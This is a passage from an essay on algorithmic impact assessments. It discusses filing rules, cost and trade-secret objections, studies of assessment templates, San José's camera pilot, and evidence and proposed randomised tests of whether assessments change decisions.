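In the filing, the business reports how many assessments it did and what kinds of data they covered, and an executive attests under penalty of perjury that the business did them. The filing doesn't include the full assessments, but the agency or the attorney general can demand them, and the business must then provide them within 30 days. This is a sensible compromise because the agency could not read thousands of long reports and can instead choose which ones to examine. The risk of a perjury charge also gives the executive a personal reason to make sure the assessments exist. But the agency can't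 tell from the filings which companies found serious problems, so it will need complaints or random checks to know where to look.

The rules also apply to automated decisions only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. An employer whose managers actually consider each application may therefore not need an assessment for its scoring tool on that ground, even if the score strongly influences them. Kentucky's bail system showed that a recommendation can change decisions a great deal even when a human still makes them.

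### Cost

The objection about cost is strongest for small organisations. If a proper assessment takes 200 hours, the work comes to 12 minutes per applicant for a lender with a thousand applicants, but less than a second per applicant for a lender with a million.

Lawmakers can respond by exempting small organisations, as Colorado's 2024 law did for many deployers with fewer than 50 employees. But a small landlord's software can harm a tenant as badly as a large landlord's. Selbst suggests instead letting a company file a shorter assessment if it follows an approach regulators have already accepted. This would save work where two uses are alike, but it would also tempt companies to treat different settings as the same.

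He also suggests timing each part of the assessment to fit the team's work. Researchers found that staff are much more willing to complete a checklist at a natural pause. A regulator that understands how companies build software can ask for each part at such a point, when the team still remembers its reasons and has the figures available.

### Trade secrets

Companies also worry that an assessment will reveal how their products work, though Reisman and colleagues doubt that a system's purpose or the results of its assessment should be secret. Filing the assessment with a regulator would keep most other secrets from competitors.

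Colorado's new law shows how to separate what must be disclosed about an AI system from what can stay secret. The person who reviews a contested decision must be able to learn the main factors behind the system's output, but has no right to its code or internal settings. A deployer may withhold trade secrets from a rejected applicant, as long as it tells the applicant that it has withheld something. The applicant can't judge whether the claim of secrecy is honest. The attorney general might be able to, but is unlikely to check many such claims with the equivalent of two-fifths of an extra full-time employee.

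### Vague standards

Companies complain that they can't tell what a good assessment looks like, and they have a point. Even New York's rules for much narrower audits leave the auditor to decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. So two honest auditors could examine the same tool and reach different results.

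Vagueness also helps companies, because they can weaken a duty only if they have room to interpret it. Selbst therefore wants the law to set clear minimum standards, including which harms a company must consider, and to leave the rest flexible. For example, a legislature might require every hiring tool to have a ratio of at least 0.8 in each job unless the employer can justify a lower one, and ask open questions about everything else. He acknowledges that companies may then treat the minimum as the goal and the regulator as an opponent.

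New York's experience suggests that a law also needs a definition of covered tools that employers can't easily avoid. The city's definition is fairly precise, but it depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool's output, which only the employer knows, so employers can use that precision to avoid the law. Colorado's new law instead covers any system whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. An employer that cut the weight of a score from 40% to 35% would probably still have to comply. The attorney general can also adopt rules with examples and presumptions, which would give companies some of the certainty they ask for. This broader definition means that more companies have to comply, including small ones, which Colorado could accept more easily because it had dropped the assessments.

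## Whether assessments find harms and change decisions

A legally required assessment helps people only if the assessors notice the important harms, the organisation changes its plans as a result, and the changes leave somebody better off. Researchers have run small experiments on what assessors notice. Case studies and reviews of older kinds of impact assessment provide mixed evidence on whether organisations change their plans. Evidence that people end up better off is much scarcer.

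### Three forms in a classroom

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes a trial of three existing forms with 38 students in a university course on AI and society. The students worked in teams of three or four during one 80-minute online class. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Each team filled in Canada's questionnaire, Microsoft's template or a form from the US CIO Council, a group of federal technology officials, for an imaginary product, a realistic video chatbot. For half of the teams, the chatbot would interview job applicants. For the others, its users could decide what to do with it.

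The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise. Half changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and their average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94.

These shifts are small, and Johnson and Heidari did not test them for statistical significance. The study also had no group that discussed the product without a form, so an hour of conversation alone might have produced the same shifts.

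The differences between forms are better evidence. Five students who used Microsoft's template, which asked about stereotyping, listed it as a top concern afterwards, and nobody who used another form did. Several who used the CIO Council's form, which asked about harm to children, began to worry about that.

If forms direct attention this strongly, an assessment may miss harms that the form leaves out. One student complained that nothing in the Canadian questionnaire had made the team consider which groups the product might harm most. The same student wanted to see which answers would have produced a lower score. That information could teach a team how to build a safer system, or only how to fill in the form to get a lower score. Another student pointed out that the questionnaire gave credit for having a procedure without specifying what it should contain.

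Many students, who had only a one-paragraph description of the product, said they knew too little about it to answer properly, and some teams made assumptions. A real team at the start of a project might not have much more information. The problem was worse for teams whose chatbot had no fixed purpose, particularly with the Canadian questionnaire, which includes questions about the system's purpose.

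### A template rated by its readers

*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes a new template that researchers developed with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts from a large technology company and revised over four rounds. The template covers a system's use, risks, mitigation, benefits and governance. Two people who had worked on an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings then answered 32 prompts about the app, and the researchers turned their answers into a report.

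Another 13 people, eight practitioners and five compliance experts, compared this report with one in a more typical format, rating both from 1 to 5. The new report averaged 3.87 for containing the information that the main AI frameworks require and 4.10 for covering the system and its effects broadly, scoring higher than the typical format on both. The two formats were rated about equally easy to use.

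The comparison favoured the new template, because the other report contained mostly the same information but left out the benefits. More importantly, the raters read finished reports about a system they had not assessed. They could judge whether a report looked complete, but would have had trouble spotting a harm its writers had not thought of. The study shows that professionals liked the template, but provides little evidence about whether a team using it would find more harms.

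Six of the 13 wanted software to help fill in the report. Bogucka and colleagues describe a system they had proposed elsewhere, in which a language model uses a team's description of a product to suggest further risks and mitigations and draft a report for experts to review. Language models have become much more capable since 2024, and one could probably now write a longer list of plausible harms than a busy team would. Judging by the classroom study, such prompts can change what people worry about. But a team that merely approves a draft may skip the thinking an assessment is supposed to cause, and Bogucka and colleagues regard what people learn from working through a template as one of its main benefits.

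### How to test what assessors notice

Neither study could count the harms that assessors missed, because nobody knew the true harms of an imaginary chatbot or of the meeting app. Researchers could count them by having assessors examine a system whose faults the researchers already know.

Researchers could give 120 teams the documents for an algorithm like the American health care one that predicted cost instead of need. Forty teams would fill out a form, 40 would edit a language model's draft, and 40 would only talk for an hour. The researchers would then count how many teams asked whether cost was a good measure of illness. If 24 of the teams with a form asked, and 12 of those that only talked, the form would have raised the detection rate from 30% to 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. That would be convincing evidence, and the experiment would be fairly cheap.

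The researchers would also have to count false alarms, since a team that lists 80 possible harms is more likely to include the real one but may not know which to fix. They would also need a fault that nobody had published, because language models have almost certainly learned about the health care algorithm from their training data, and many professionals have read about it.

### San José's street cameras

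In July 2023, the city council of San José, California, told its staff to find out whether object-detection software could help enforce a 72-hour limit on street parking. That December the city began mounting cameras on municipal vehicles in one district. Software companies used the images to train programs to recognise potholes, illegal dumping and obstructed bike lanes, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

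San José's chief information officer, Khaled Tawfik, told *Governing* that officials wanted to know where to send homeless outreach teams, and that his department was not sharing information with the police during the pilot. The city's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*, however, allowed police to ask for stored footage.

San José city staff described the project in *Detecting Road Issues and Debris in San José*, a form they offered to other governments as an example. Under risks, they listed missed potholes, stolen pictures of residents' faces and changes in the law. They also considered bias in some detail, including the chance that the software would mistake old cars in poor areas for abandoned ones. They did not discuss what might happen to someone whose tent or car the software identified correctly.

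Residents asked what the software was for during a community impact assessment that the city's privacy staff had arranged with a lab at Data & Society. Young and Kneese (2025) describe the assessment from the lab's side in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Many participants feared that the city would use the software to penalise homeless people instead of helping them find housing. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters. Most of the residents the lab heard from worked for immigrant rights, while the city itself contacted organisations representing homeless people.

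In 2024, while the assessment was still under way, the *Guardian* ran a front-page story about the pilot. The reporter, Todd Feathers, called it the country's first attempt at automated surveillance of homelessness, and a campaign group called it dystopian. The city then shifted its focus from detecting encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety.

Young and Kneese mainly credit the article with making the city act. It raised many of the same concerns as the residents but reached far more people. The assessment helped by identifying road safety as something residents wanted, so the city had a popular alternative ready. This account is more believable because the assessors credit a journalist with doing what they had hoped to do themselves.

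The city may have had other reasons. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of the city's status report, staff removed encampments from the tests because of privacy concerns and limited capacity. The system detected lived-in vehicles with 12.5% accuracy, compared with 97% for potholes. A city would have good reason to drop a feature that worked so badly even if nobody had objected. The privacy concerns might have come from the residents or the newspaper, so these explanations may overlap.

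It's also unclear how complete the change was. In September 2025, the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the cameras could detect, though this may describe the original pilot. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* covers the second phase and mentions potholes, dumping and debris, but not tents or lived-in vehicles. In *San José reports 97 percent pothole detection in AI pilot* (Thorpe, 2025), a city spokesperson said public feedback had led to a stronger focus on blocked bike lanes.

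### What the assessors concluded

Young and Kneese conclude that impact assessments are useful for bringing people together and recording their concerns, but rarely include anything that forces an organisation to act. They want future assessors to report directly to senior officials and to hold some sessions in public. City staff had told them that earlier publication could have answered some of the concerns in the *Guardian*. They also value the delay an assessment causes, because it gives staff time to reconsider.

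Their last suggestion, working with journalists and campaign groups, is harder to carry out. Assessors usually need an organisation's cooperation to examine a system before launch, and an organisation that expects them to brief reporters may not let them in. A law requiring organisations to give assessors access would ease this problem.

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports similar results from two other pilots. In South Africa, people who assessed a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence warned that it could retraumatise them. In San Francisco, participants worried that users would become dependent on a company's wellness chatbot. The lab concludes that people need no technical expertise to question a system's premise or predict its consequences. In San José, residents raised a risk that the city's own form had left out, which supports this conclusion. But the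 lab did not set out to check how many of these predictions came true.

The lab turned its method into Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), which is for agencies without large technical teams. An agency holds two 90-minute sessions with each community group, one to explain AI and one to discuss the proposed system. The toolkit recommends providing gift cards, interpreters and childcare. It advises agencies to start the assessment when they first conceive a project and to publish the results. It states that the process does not measure the changes a system causes.

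### The Dutch human rights assessment

The Netherlands has an instrument for holding such a discussion inside an organisation, the Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA). Officials use it early on to consider how an algorithm would affect fundamental rights, and can raise other problems, such as whether it would be effective. It is meant to stop them from adopting an algorithm hastily. Dialogic's *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026) explains that Utrecht University and Dialogic, a research firm, wrote a new version for the interior ministry. The new version is linked to the EU's AI Act, so that organisations can use it for the rights assessment in Article 27. Organisations that do so will probably still have to enter their results in the European Commission's template once it is final.

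An instrument like this is hard to evaluate because much of its value lies in the discussion it prompts. A count of completed forms would miss an agency that abandoned a bad plan halfway through, which might be the best result. Evaluators would do better to record each plan before the discussion, compare it with the plan six months later, and ask the participants separately why it changed.

### Evidence from health and environmental assessments

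Governments have assessed the effects of their plans on health and the environment for decades, so researchers have many more cases to study. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, reports strikingly different results:

| Study | Assessments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues (2011) | 135 health assessments from several countries | Little evidence that plans took up health issues or that anyone acted on them |
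| Haigh and colleagues, Harris and colleagues (2013) | 47 health assessments in Australia and New Zealand | 65% led directly to changes in policy |
| European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies (2007) | 17 health case studies | All but one effective in some way |
| Hess and Satcher (2013) | 50 American environmental justice cases, mostly about individual projects | 33 led to a remedy such as a cleanup, compensation or a halt to construction |

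Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define "effective". The European Observatory used four categories, which the Scottish Government review sets out:

| Effectiveness | Did the decision change? | Did officials properly acknowledge the issue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | Yes | Officials drop a plan because of the assessment |
| General | No | Yes | Officials explain why they rejected the advice |
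| Opportunistic | Yes | No | Officials would have made the same decision anyway |
| None | No | No | Officials ignore the assessment |

The Observatory counted the first three as effective in some way, so an assessment could count as effective even if it changed nothing. San José is hard to place in this table. The city changed its plans in the direction residents wanted, but if the newspaper article or the poor accuracy would have led to the same decision anyway, the assessment was only opportunistically effective.

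The Australian and New Zealand figure of 65% is more informative because it refers to actual policy changes. But someone had to judge whether an assessment caused each change, and the people who know most about that are often those who wrote the assessment. In the same research, 94% of 45 authors thought their assessments had made a difference. They may be right, but few people would say that months of their own work had made none. Some of the 47 assessments were also meant to support a decision that officials had already largely made.

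The study also lacked a comparison group. Plans change for many reasons while officials draft them. Suppose 65 of 100 plans change after an assessment, and 50 of 100 similar plans change without one. The assessments would then account for at most 15 of the 65 changes. Even 15 could be an overestimate if agencies mostly assess plans they are already willing to revise. In Ireland, for example, officials applied "poverty proofing" mainly to policies that were already meant to reduce poverty.

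Counting changes can also make assessments look less effective than they are. An official who expects an assessment may remove the most harmful part of a plan before anyone writes the plan down, and a researcher who reads only the final report will not know. Low figures such as those of Gray and colleagues may therefore leave out some early effects.

The review is clearer about why assessments fail. Officials often start them after they have already chosen an option. Of 54 health assessments of policies that the European Observatory examined, only half reached the decision-makers. Dunlop and colleagues studied 31 assessments of proposed regulations in the EU and Britain, and found that officials used 13 to understand the problem better but treated 16 as a formality. (An assessment could fall into more than one category.)

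Learning is the benefit of assessments most often cited in the literature. Interviewees in England, the Netherlands and Northern Ireland reported that health assessments had made decision-makers more aware of health, which might improve later plans. But Hertin and colleagues found few cases in which an assessment led officials to question how they had defined the problem. This suggests that algorithmic assessments may rarely lead an agency to ask whether it needs a model at all.

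### How to find out whether people benefit

Even when an organisation changes a system, the people it affects may be no better off. San José's parking officers can still find lived-in vehicles by walking down the street. To learn whether the change helped homeless people, someone would have to compare how often the city fined them, towed their vehicles or found them housing with and without the change. The Hess and Satcher cases come closest to such evidence because a cleanup or compensation helps people directly, but they too lack a comparison group.

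A government could get much better evidence by introducing an assessment duty in stages. Imagine 30 agencies that use software to decide on benefit claims. The government draws lots to divide them into three groups of ten. Group A must start assessing its systems after one year and group B after two, while group C waits until the study is over. Each year, independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of refusals from every agency and record how many were wrong. The results might look like this:

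| Share of refusals that were wrong | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (duty from year 2) | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Group B (duty from year 3) | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Group C (no duty yet) | 10% | 9% | 8% |

In year 2, wrongful refusals fell by three percentage points in group A and by one point in the other groups, perhaps because software was improving everywhere. The duty therefore accounts for about two points. Group B's results in year 3 point to the same effect, which makes a coincidence less likely. Someone who looked only at group A would have attributed a three-point fall to the duty in the first year and a four-point fall by the second.

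The reviewers would need to re-examine about 2,900 refusals under the duty and as many without it to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 7% and 9%. They would need more than that because the lottery assigns whole agencies rather than single cases. The review would be expensive, but a large benefits system makes that many refusals quickly, and the reviewers would also find people the government owes money.

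The reviewers must be independent because agencies that assess their systems will look harder for mistakes, so their own records might show more wrongful refusals after the duty begins, even as the true number falls. The government should also settle the list of systems before it draws lots, or agencies could relabel some of them, as several American agencies did in 2026. If an agency drops its software because of an assessment, the study has to keep following its claimants, since the replacement might treat them better or worse.

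Agencies waiting for the duty to apply to them may start to improve early, which would make the duty look less effective than it is. The study would also be of little use for detecting rare disasters, because a system that ruins a few dozen lives may barely affect an average. Researchers would still need to investigate such cases individually.

The reviewers could also record staff hours. The Scottish review found the evidence on costs and benefits too patchy and dated to discuss, so even governments with long experience of impact assessments may not know whether the assessments are worth the money. Governments often phase in new duties anyway, and choosing the order at random would add little cost. The White House budget office instead gave every federal agency the same April 2026 deadline, which left researchers no later group of agencies for comparison.
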